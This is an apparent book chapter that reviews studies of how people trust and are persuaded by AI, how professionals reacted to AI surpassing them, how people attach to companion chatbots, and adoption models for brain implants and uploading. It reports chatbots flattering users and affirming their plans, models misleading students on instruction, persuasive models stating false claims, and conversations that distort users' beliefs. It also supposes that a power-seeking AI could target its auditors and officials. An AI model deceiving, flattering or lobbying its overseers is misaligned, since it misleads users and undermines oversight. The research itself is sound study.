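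The experience machine is easier to accept than destructive uploading in another way. The body stays alive in the tank, and most philosophers who discuss the story assume that the person who enters is the one who enjoys the experiences. Destructive uploading kills the body, and it is uncertain whether the person survives. Someone could therefore be willing to spend the rest of their life in Nozick's tank and still refuse to be uploaded.

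## Experiments on trusting machines and being persuaded by them

Participants in the experience machine studies decided alone, but people deciding whether to accept a superintelligence, or to merge with one, would probably discuss it with an AI first, and the AI might know far more than they did. Well before chatbots existed, psychologists began testing how people treat machines with better judgement than their own. Newer experiments measure how much a conversation with an AI can change someone's opinion.

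### Aversion and appreciation

For years, researchers generally believed that people distrust machines even when the machines are better. The best-known evidence came from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In its first study, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer and predicted how well real past students had done, as a percentile of the class, from facts such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. Some participants first made 15 practice predictions, some saw 15 of the model's, some did both and some did neither. After each prediction they made or saw, they learned the true answer. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would count in ten paid rounds, at a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

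Choosing the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for choosing their own predictions. Yet people who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform them. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered their confidence in it, but seeing their own, usually larger mistakes did not lower their confidence in themselves.

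Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice that it was 163 pounds, and guessed again. The true weight was 164. Some read that an algorithm had calculated the figure, and the others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both were true, because the algorithm simply took the average. Logg and colleagues measured the influence of the advice like this:

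weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

A score of 0 means someone ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The average was 0.45 for advice from the algorithm and 0.30 for the same advice from people. At those averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would have changed their guess to 152 after advice from the algorithm and to 149 after advice from people.

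The two findings are compatible. Nobody in the weight experiment saw the algorithm make a mistake, and Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's participants also tended to choose the model if they had not seen it perform. People seem to expect a lot of machines and to lose trust in them when they see errors. The preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was a person's own estimate. Professional forecasters relied on algorithms less than the public did, which made them less accurate.

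*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, suggest that people are averse to AI in some situations and appreciate it in others. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 effects from 76,142 participants and found mild aversion on average, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They add that this aversion depends on context, is changing fast and often results from how researchers study it. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the task doesn't call for personal treatment. According to MIT Sloan, more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants support this.

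Whether patients prefer a human or an AI depends partly on how well they think each performs. An influential study had concluded that patients always prefer a human. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed its data and found that this held only when the two had equally good records. When patients knew that the AI performed better, they preferred the AI. People might therefore readily take a superintelligence's advice on engineering or investments, but they might be slower to take its advice on whether to merge with it, since few decisions are more personal.

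### Deferring to a chatbot

The older algorithms gave only a number. A chatbot can also argue for its answer, which makes its errors harder to notice. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer 30 difficult questions about science, logic and probability, and then discuss five of them with a language model. The researchers had told the model which answer to argue for. Depending on the student, it was right on all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, which the student had felt unsure about, it always disagreed with them.

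| The model's record on the first four questions | Followed it on the fifth, after learning the right answers | Followed it on the fifth, without learning them |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback on which answers were right, students trusted a model that had been wrong four times in a row as much as one that had been right four times. The two columns come from separate experiments with about 125 students each, but a third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to the conditions and found the same pattern. In the third experiment, the model argued against the correct answer each student was most confident in. With feedback, 67% of students gave in to a previously helpful model and 21% to an unhelpful one. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. A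 hint with no conversation persuaded far fewer people.

This is a serious problem for advice about merger, because the feedback would come too late or not at all. Nobody could check beforehand whether destructive uploading preserves the person, and afterwards the upload would remember being that person either way. The students were also poor at telling why the model was wrong. Even those who received feedback considered honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely, although the model was following instructions to mislead them.

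Access to AI advice can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about tiny visual details in films, chosen so that the AI tool would nearly always be wrong. In one experiment, people without the tool declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could consult it. In another, access to the tool cut correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100.

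Participants were somewhat more careful when they gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one. They consulted the tool a little less and got more answers right. But in the experiment that reminded them of the stakes before every question, those with the tool still declined to answer only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those without it. People might check much harder before an operation on their brain than they did for ten cents.

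More detailed explanations can make people agree with an AI more often without helping them tell good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave correct advice in 75% of cases, and participants saw versions of it that differed in detail. With the more detailed version, they followed correct advice more often (77% against 68%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35% against 44%). Overall, participants deferred too little, since about two thirds of the advice they rejected was correct.

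Trusting an adviser more doesn't always mean acting differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first talked to ChatGPT, some to another participant and some to nobody. Participants rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Average donations were £26 after talking to the AI, £28 after talking to a person and £30 with no advice, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

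The AI may have had little effect because it mostly went along with people. It affirmed their plans in 87% of conversations, while human advisers did so in 47%. When the researchers asked the same model directly what it would do, it chose to give the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. A chatbot like this would probably reassure both people who wanted to merge and people who didn't. The outcome could be very different if a company trained the chatbot to favour one side.

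### How far AI can change opinions

In an early test of AI as a deliberate persuader, Salvi and colleagues had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4 online (*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, 2024). In some debates, the opponent received personal information about the participant. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that people would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 82% higher than when they debated a person who didn't have it. If the probability had been 50%, for example, that increase would bring it to about 65%. Without the information, GPT-4's advantage was 21%, which could have been due to chance.

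A much larger study found that personalisation added little to persuasion, although the earlier result had made it look like the main danger. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. Giving the model personal information increased the persuasive effect by less than half a point on average. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that the findings may conflict because researchers use personal information in different ways.

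The models persuaded people most when they gave them more information. Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted people's views by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Techniques that persuasion experts recommend, such as appealing to the listener's own moral values, did worse than the simple instruction. Extra training also mattered, and two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. But more persuasive models tended to be less accurate. In one comparison, the instruction to concentrate on facts reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%.

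The newest trials compared AI with skilled people. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters could choose the issues, prepare in advance and compete for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them could practise against the AI and study what it would have said in their place.

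| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online volunteers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 to 14 |

No individual persuader reliably beat the AI. Its advantage seems to have come from speed and volume. It replied within a second and wrote 294 words at a time, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to short, slow messages, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted very well how persuasive it was, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

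The AI also increased donations of real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave about 7 pence more. The AI in Maier's experiment had no effect, which could be because it wasn't instructed to raise donations or because far more money was at stake.

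Most of the effect on opinions faded. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of it remained after a month. In the 2026 trials, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a longer-lasting change in an experiment in which GPT-4 discussed people's own conspiracy beliefs with them. Belief fell by about 21%, and the effect persisted two months later.

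### Could a superintelligence talk people into merging?

Some writers expect a superintelligence to win people over by argument alone. The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI slightly more persuasive than political geniuses might manage this by talking privately to each user, without anything like mind control. Such politicians have sometimes taken power in troubled times using ordinary human abilities, and AI companies can already reach almost a billion people through their chatbots.

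The newest experiments strengthen this argument. Of the people who initially opposed the policy they discussed with the AI, 48% supported it afterward. If one conversation had the same effect on the 59% of Americans who opposed uploading in the AIMS survey, opposition would fall, at least for the rest of the day, to about 31%.

Sceptics reply that words cannot persuade people to do some things. *levels of superpersuasion* quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who is confident that no intelligence could find ten words that would make him kill himself. The essay tends to agree, but leaves open how persuasive a confined AI could be. Caplan's example allows very few words and asks for a drastic act, whereas a real persuader could talk for years and would describe uploading as a way to live longer. The example does show that changing someone's opinion about policy is a poor test of whether they would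 give up their body. The experiments mostly covered policies that people could support without personal sacrifice, while many objections to uploading involve religion, disgust or fear of death.

The need to hold people's attention also limits persuasion. Participants were paid for the 2026 conversations, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues note that how many people a message reaches often matters more than how persuasive it is. If one adult in ten had such a conversation, average opinion would shift by about 1.3 points at first and 0.2 points some months later. But people who talk to a chatbot every day already give it their attention, and many are emotionally attached to it. If each monthly conversation added 13 points and 40% of the accumulated effect survived until the next one, the shift would eventually alternate between 9 points just before a conversation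 and 22 just after. Later conversations would probably add less than the first, but researchers have not yet tested this.

People may also discount a source that they know has something to gain, though they couldn't do so if an AI hid its interest. Earlier research on human persuasion, which Jones and colleagues review, found that people rely less on sources they consider untrustworthy, and most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies. Yet labelling a message as AI-generated has not reduced its effect in experiments. Such a label identifies the writer but not the writer's aims, so these results don't show how people would react to a company's chatbot recommending the company's own implant. Participants in the 2026 trials were not told whether they were talking to a human or an AI, and the AI had no obvious interest in the outcome.

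Rival AIs could also argue against merging. This would protect people only if they heard both sides and the companies that control the best models let those models argue either side.

The existing results are weak evidence of what a much stronger system could do. In the 2025 study, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. If that trend continued, a hundredfold increase would add only about 3 points. But the trend was unclear among the most advanced commercial models because their training differed in other ways. If AI's advantage comes mainly from supplying more information, it may be close to a limit, since people can read only so fast. A superintelligence might instead find better arguments or learn over several years what moves a particular person, and an experiment with a single short conversation would not detect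 either.

A superintelligence might also not need to persuade the public. An AI seeking wider powers could concentrate on the people who audit it, or on a few hundred officials who decide whether to permit a new implant. Average effects measured on thousands of strangers are weak evidence of how such people would respond to months of individual attention.

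## How people behave toward AI that has overtaken or befriended them

Experiments with AI usually last minutes, but some groups have lived for years with machines that outperform them. Go and chess players lost to computers long ago, and mathematicians and code-breakers had a similar shock in 2026. Many other people have become attached to chatbots, and a few treat AI as sacred. These cases show how people act when their careers, money or relationships are at stake. But nearly all professional Go players and research mathematicians care about their fields far more than the public does, and none of the machines outperformed people at everything.

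### Go and chess

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, by four games to one. Lee retired in November 2019, aged 36, and told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that AI was "an entity that cannot be defeated". His retirement is weak evidence that superior machines destroy the will to compete, because he had played on for more than three years after the match and was also in a long dispute with the Korean players' association. Other leading players kept competing, including Ke Jie, who lost all three of his games against AlphaGo in 2017. Shin Jin-seo, who later topped the world rankings, learned so much from AI that fans called him "Shintelligence".

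In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues analyzed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a program stronger than any human to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have chosen. The smaller the difference, the better the human move. Professionals made significantly better moves after superhuman AI arrived. They also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these tended to be better than earlier new moves.

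The study had no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, so other changes in training may have contributed. The data also cover only people who kept playing, and don't show whether they enjoyed the game as much. Still, the professionals evidently did not give up, since they studied the AI's moves and then played each other without it.

Chess players have had longer to adjust, and people clearly have not lost interest in the game even though a phone can beat them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and within about a decade software on an ordinary computer could do the same. In December 2022, Chess.com passed 100 million registered accounts, though some people have several and many rarely play. Much of the growth came from the pandemic lockdowns and a popular television series, so the figure doesn't show that machines made chess popular.

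In both games, organisers forbid players to consult a computer during play, and spectators want to know which person will win. Most workers lack this protection. An employer who needs a bridge design or a translation has no such reason to prefer a human.

### Mathematicians' first reactions

Mathematics had no rule to keep machines out. When AI solved a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow in September 2026, one mathematician compared it to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, according to Howlett (2026), in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*. The comparison understates the effect on the profession, because a theorem needs to be proved only once, whereas Kasparov could still be the best human player after he lost.

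Mathematicians' anxiety about AI had been building since the summer. *The summer AI ate math* (Howlett, 2026) reports that Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, told the field's largest congress in July that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices". A few days earlier, an Anthropic model had disproved the long-standing Jacobian conjecture with an equation short enough for a social media post. Coda Story reports that on 2 August Tasmin Chu, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, wrote that language models were an existential threat to the mathematical community and that top mathematicians Chu knew were "crashing out".

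After the September result, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he never again expected to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes him and describes a talk at Berkeley two days after the announcement. Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left academia for an AI company, told an audience of about 150 students and staff that their profession might not exist when the students graduated. The audience was angry and interrupted every slide with questions.

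People reacted most strongly when AI reached their own subject. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen recalls spending a couple of years of graduate school on a problem that an OpenAI system later made progress on. Earlier AI results had impressed Yuen, but this one "hits home in a way the previous announcements did not". If others react similarly, polls taken before AI reaches their own work will underestimate how upset they will be.

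In November the number theorist Levent Alpöge proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis in about six weeks of work with Anthropic's Claude. The result implies the original Riemann hypothesis, which is 167 years old. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of computer code, which a proof checker has verified but people do not yet understand. At almost the same time, an independent Italian mathematician who had worked on the hypothesis for nearly 12 years hurriedly released an unfinished manuscript.

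### What young mathematicians said in a survey

People with something dramatic to say are more likely to be quoted, so the best check on the quotations is an anonymous survey that three doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published on 29 October, before the Riemann proof. The respondents were 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. The table combines figures from Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) and from *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026).

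| Topic | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics, compared with mid-July | 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a job that can lead to tenure | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Using AI in research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

The students had originally planned a small questionnaire in their own department, so that they could write to the department about the problems AI was causing. Upset people had more reason to answer the questionnaire and pass it on, and the students warn that the respondents are not a representative sample. The true figures for young mathematicians are probably less gloomy. But contented people would have had to be several times less likely to respond for the real balance to be even. On motivation, for example, nearly eight respondents had lost some for every one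 who had gained any.

Far fewer people had acted on these feelings. In the survey, 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI and 56% were undecided, but only 8%, about 20 people, had decided to change them. More may follow, since the survey came out less than two months after the Millennium Prize result, and someone halfway through a doctorate can't leave at once without losing years of work. In *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, Tasmin Chu predicts that early-career mathematicians will leave en masse within five years. Neither the prediction nor the survey establishes how many will leave, but the gap between 81% and 8% is a reason to be careful with any poll in which people say they would refuse or abandon something.

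DeepTech reports that more than 60% of the respondents who used AI in their research paid for it themselves. About 17% of all respondents, or roughly 45 people, spent $200 a month out of modest stipends on the most expensive version of ChatGPT. If the same people answered the questions about liking and paying, at least 15% of the AI users were paying for something they disliked using, because 55% disliked it and more than 60% paid for it.

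DeepTech attributes the spending mostly to a fear of falling behind in the race to publish. This closely resembles a collective trap, since a student who refuses to use AI competes for jobs with students who use it to search the literature, find mistakes and prove intermediate results. The pressure led people who understood the technology well and strongly disliked it to adopt it within months. Musk and Altman expect the same kind of pressure to drive people to merge with AI.

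However, buying a subscription is much easier than having an operation, because the students could cancel at the end of the month and nothing entered their bodies. The case shows that competition can overcome dislike at $200 a month, but not that it would overcome a fear of surgery or a religious objection.

Some respondents also stopped publicising unfinished work in case colleagues used AI to solve the problem first. One described a visitor who heard about a problem the respondent's group was still studying and came back with an AI-generated proof. When asked how they would feel if AI solved a problem they were working on, 86 people said "very unhappy" and six said "very happy".

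### Refusing, adapting and welcoming it

Some mathematicians have refused to use AI at all, and colleagues call them "AI vegans". The term came up at an MIT panel in November, which Jennifer Chu (2026) describes in *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future*. Nobody has published a reliable count of these mathematicians. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* describes two collaborations, one that excluded AI on ethical grounds and one that treated it as an indispensable partner. Both produced important results, so mathematicians could still do good research without AI in 2026. That may change if the gap between people and machines keeps growing.

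Others tried to slow AI down or get institutions to act. In September, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, asked its president to declare an AI "emergency", according to Luckhurst's *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (2026). They were a small minority of the society's members, who number well over a thousand across all the sciences. The society held a meeting, which filled a lecture hall and drew more than 750 people online. Ben Green, one of the organisers, opened it by saying there was potential for a golden age of mathematics but "much of what we value is ..." (Plus Maths, *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*, 2026).

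Ono's case shows that someone can move quickly from grief to adaptation. Ono told Physics Today about being depressed for two months after finding that a model had read all of Ono's papers and could discuss their subject at a level a new graduate student would take months to reach. Ono then joined a company that trains AI to do mathematics. That job comes with a financial interest in the technology, which may explain some of the hostility at Berkeley.

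In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose a more general plan for adapting, in which mathematicians stop competing with machines to produce theorems and concentrate on understanding, judging and explaining them. Universities would hire people based on talks, discussions and oral examinations, since a published paper no longer proves its author's ability. Mathematicians would also use AI to help check and repair the existing literature. Tristan Buckmaster made a similar point about understanding at the MIT panel: "For math to be important, it has to have human understanding."

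This plan could fail because AI may become better at explaining mathematics too, as a superintelligence would be by definition. Then people would keep doing mathematics only if they, or whoever pays them, valued human understanding for its own sake, as chess fans value human play. *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes a 2014 book in which Jordan Ellenberg was more relaxed. He wrote that whenever computers took over a kind of research, mathematicians had reclassified it as computation and moved on. But he made an exception for machines that completely surpass human mental powers, which is the case people now worry about.

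Purely enthusiastic responses are harder to find, although 31% of the MIT survey's respondents liked using AI. Etingof and Gerovitch call the expected growth in mathematical knowledge extremely exciting but say it comes "at a steep price". *Math after AI* (2026) describes some mathematicians as excited and others as grieving, and its author feels both. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) considers the change irreversible and declines to discuss whether it is good. Baker also says some colleagues had been in denial, insisting that AI was overhyped and that they could carry on as before.

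Grief, withdrawal, adaptation and enthusiasm can therefore overlap in the same person. A student can mourn the old way of working, think about leaving, and pay for the best model in the meantime. Pollsters who asked mathematicians only how they felt about AI would have found the profession largely opposed to it, even though a company would have concluded from its sales figures that mathematicians loved it.

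### Code-breakers and computer science students

Code-breakers' feelings about AI seem to have depended on how much they had already put into the work. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) describes Carter Church, a 27-year-old AI engineer who used an OpenAI model to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. Church needed to learn "very little" about codes or the period and felt "an unbelievable sense of satisfaction". Satoshi Tomokiyo, 58, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, saw AI crack most of them in about a month. Tomokiyo was pleased to have the solutions but uneasy that they had taken so little effort, and a fellow code-breaker reported feeling "useless".

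These are only three people, but the pattern makes sense. AI gave the newcomer an ability that would have taken years to acquire, and took away what made the experts special. Merger might divide people in the same way. An implant that made everyone brilliant at mathematics would offer most to people who are bad at it and least to those whose status depends on being good at it. These experts would have a particular reason to object, though they might also be the first to face competition from people with implants.

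Students who are still choosing a subject can avoid a field more easily than established experts can leave it. Enrolment in computer science at US universities has recently fallen after years of growth. Unlike the MIT survey, enrolment counts don't rely on volunteers, but they don't record why students chose something else. Press reports link the fall to AI and the loss of entry-level programming jobs, and some students may simply have followed the job market, as they did after earlier slumps in the technology industry. Graduate programmes also depend heavily on foreign students, whose numbers change with visa policy.

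### How many people are attached to AI

Far more people have come to know AI as a companion than as a professional rival, though how many depends on which uses are counted. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 US teenagers for Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, 72% had tried an AI companion at least once, which could include asking a fictional character for a single joke. Fewer, 52%, used one at least a few times a month, and a third had used one for friendship, romance, emotional support or other social purposes.

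Usage records from general chatbots suggest that companionship is a small part of what adults use them for. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) classified a large sample of messages without anyone reading them individually. About 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were games or role-play. These are shares of messages rather than people, and they exclude companion apps. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so even 2% of messages is a very large number of personal conversations.

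In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million of roughly 800 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. This may be an underestimate, because OpenAI counted only people whose messages showed these signs in a given week. Someone who is deeply attached may talk mostly about dinner or work, as people do with a husband or wife. OpenAI also has an obvious interest in a low figure.

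### When a company changes or removes the companion

People's attachment to an AI companion is easiest to see when they lose it. In February 2023, the company behind Replika, an app that lets people create an AI friend or partner, removed erotic role-play for all users, shortly after Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Many users felt that their companion's whole personality had changed. They described the loss as a bereavement, and moderators of a large online forum posted links to suicide prevention services. In March the company restored the old version for people who had joined before February.

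The app had about two million users then, of whom 250,000 paid, according to Reuters. The forum posts show that some people reacted to a software update much as they might to a death or a breakup. We can't tell from the posts how many of the two million were grieving, because people who post after such a change are likely to be the most upset.

A larger protest followed in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model that many users found warmer. Users objected so strongly that OpenAI brought it back for paying customers within days. Huiqian Lai (2026) studied 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to keep the model and found that some users had lost a tool that suited their work, while others felt they had lost a friend. Lai concluded that taking away people's choice had turned private complaints into a collective protest about rights.

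When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. With 800 million users, that could be as many as 800,000 people. Only paying customers could still choose GPT-4o, so the percentage understates how common the attachment was among people who could act on it. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users. The protesters were still a small minority, but they were well organised and had already made OpenAI reverse a decision.

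These protests are ambiguous evidence about merger. They show that some people will fight to keep a machine they love, and such people might well be open to a closer connection. But the protesters wanted to keep the companion they knew and resisted the newer, more capable one, which looks like status quo bias. They had also learned that a company can change or delete something they depend on without asking. The same could happen to someone with an implant that needs its maker's software, or to an uploaded person running on rented computers, and the Replika users might see that danger sooner than most.

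### Loneliness, dependence and delusion

People with AI companions are often lonely, but it is hard to tell whether the companions help. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to one temporarily reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching videos did, which helps explain why people go back.

Longer use looks less reassuring. Fang and colleagues (2025), working at MIT and OpenAI, had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation. People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the study didn't randomly assign how long people used it, so the heavy users might have changed in these ways anyway. A trial that assigned some people to long daily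 use and others to none would test this better, though it might be hard to justify ethically if long use is harmful.

Some users develop delusions during long conversations with chatbots, such as the belief that they have made a historic discovery or awakened a conscious being. In the same October 2025 estimates, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people. The figure doesn't show how many people already had delusions when they came to ChatGPT and how many developed them there. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, several times the rate OpenAI found, so many people with psychosis would be among ChatGPT's users even if it harmed nobody.

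Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude by their potential to distort a user's beliefs, judgements or actions. About one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, for instance because the model confirmed an unfounded theory. Users tended to rate conversations with distorting potential more highly than others. This preference matters more for the future than the present frequency, because a company that trains its models to please people could unintentionally make the problem worse.

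### Worship and spiritual advice

Organised worship of AI has attracted few people. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer known for work on self-driving cars, founded a church called Way of the Future, which became publicly known in 2017. Its documents described the worship of a "Godhead" based on AI. The church never held regular services, and Levandowski closed it at the end of 2020 and gave its funds, about $175,000, to a civil rights organisation. In 2023 he told Bloomberg that it was starting again with a couple of thousand people, though joining a mailing list or expressing interest takes much less commitment than giving up one's earlier religion.

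*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), by Adele Lopez, describes users, mainly of GPT-4o, whose chatbots began to write mystical texts about spirals, recursion and awakening. Some users came to see themselves as partners of a conscious being and posted its texts online, along with prompts that could produce similar personas in other people's chatbots. Journalists called this movement, which had no founder, "spiralism". The number of people involved can't be estimated from the public posts Lopez used, because one enthusiast can post in several forums and some of the writers may have been role-playing.

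Asking AI for spiritual advice is much more common than worshipping it. The New York Times reported in 2025 that people had downloaded one app, Bible Chat, more than 30 million times. In a survey the same year by Barna Group, a firm that studies religion in America, about 30% of US adults agreed at least somewhat that spiritual advice from AI was as trustworthy as a pastor's. Some of them presumably think highly of AI, but an atheist who trusts neither could also agree. Most users of a Bible app are using it to practise an existing religion.

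In studies of worshippers, robot preachers have been less convincing than human ones. Jackson and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, first studied visitors to a Buddhist temple in Japan that had a robot preacher. They then randomly assigned visitors to a Taoist temple to hear a sermon from a robot or a person. In both studies, people found the robot less credible and felt less committed to their religion after hearing it. The robots delivered fixed sermons and could not answer questions, so a chatbot that can discuss a believer's own troubles might do better. But a preacher's authority depends partly on having made sacrifices for the faith, so a machine with nothing to give up may still lack some of that authority, however well it speaks.

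## How earlier radical technologies were adopted

Technologies that entered the body, or that upset beliefs about birth and death, are closer precedents for implants and uploading than chatbots are, because people can use a chatbot without an operation and stop whenever they like. Some, such as in vitro fertilisation (IVF), became ordinary within a generation. Few people have accepted others, such as human cloning, and a forecast about merger has to account for both outcomes.

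### Rogers's five traits

In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the American sociologist Everett Rogers tried to explain why some new things spread quickly and others slowly or not at all. He argued that people adopt a technology sooner if they think it is better than what they have, if it fits their values and habits, if it is easy to understand and use, if they can try it first, and if they can see how it has worked for others. The table rates merger on these traits, but the ratings are judgements because neither technology is on sale.

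| Trait | Brain implant for a healthy person | Destructive uploading |
|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | Unproven, since a phone already gives access to AI | Very large for a dying person if it works, doubtful for a healthy one |
| Compatibility | Poor for many religious people, better for enthusiasts | Very poor, since it conflicts with common beliefs about death |
| Ease | Perhaps easy to use, but getting it takes brain surgery | Nothing to learn beforehand, but hard to understand |
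| Trial | Partial, since users could switch it off and surgeons could often remove it | None |
| Visibility | Good if users clearly outperform other people | Mixed, since relatives could talk to the upload but couldn't check that the person had survived |

Uploading does worst on ease of trial, because nobody can try it and then undo it. A non-destructive scan wouldn't help much, since the copy would have the experience and the original would only hear about it. Moravec's imaginary patient gets a trial of sorts, but only until the surgeon removes the tissue. People considering an implant could start with a removable wearable device that does some of the same things.

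Rogers warned that researchers mostly study innovations that succeeded, which he called a pro-innovation bias. The traits he identified also don't definitively predict how many people will eventually adopt a technology.

### The Bass model

In 1969 Frank Bass, a marketing researcher, published an equation for how adoption grows over time:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

- F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, from 0 to 1.
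- t is time, usually in years, and dF/dt is how fast F is growing.
- p is the coefficient of innovation, the yearly rate at which people who have not yet adopted do so regardless of what others do.
- q is the coefficient of imitation, which measures how much that rate rises as others adopt.
- 1 − F is the share of eventual adopters who have not adopted yet.

To find the share of the whole population, F has to be multiplied by a ceiling, the percentage who will ever adopt. Suppose the ceiling for brain implants is 20%, the share of Americans who told Pew in 2021 that they would want a chip. Averages from studies of earlier products are p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. At launch, adoption runs at 3% of eventual adopters a year, or 0.6% of the population. Once half of them have an implant, the rate among the rest is 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.22 a year. The number of new adopters peaks at

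t = ln(q/p) ÷ (p + q) = ln(0.38/0.03) ÷ 0.41 ≈ 6.2 years

By then about 9% of the population has an implant. Growth slows from there, and the total never passes 20%.

The ceiling is an input to the model, and early sales predict it poorly. The table compares this example with one in which the ceiling is 60%, p is 0.01 and q is 0.36, which are also ordinary values.

| Years after launch | Share of population with a 20% ceiling | Share of population with a 60% ceiling |
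|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 6.6% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 16.3% | 31.0% |
| 20 | 19.9% | 58.7% |

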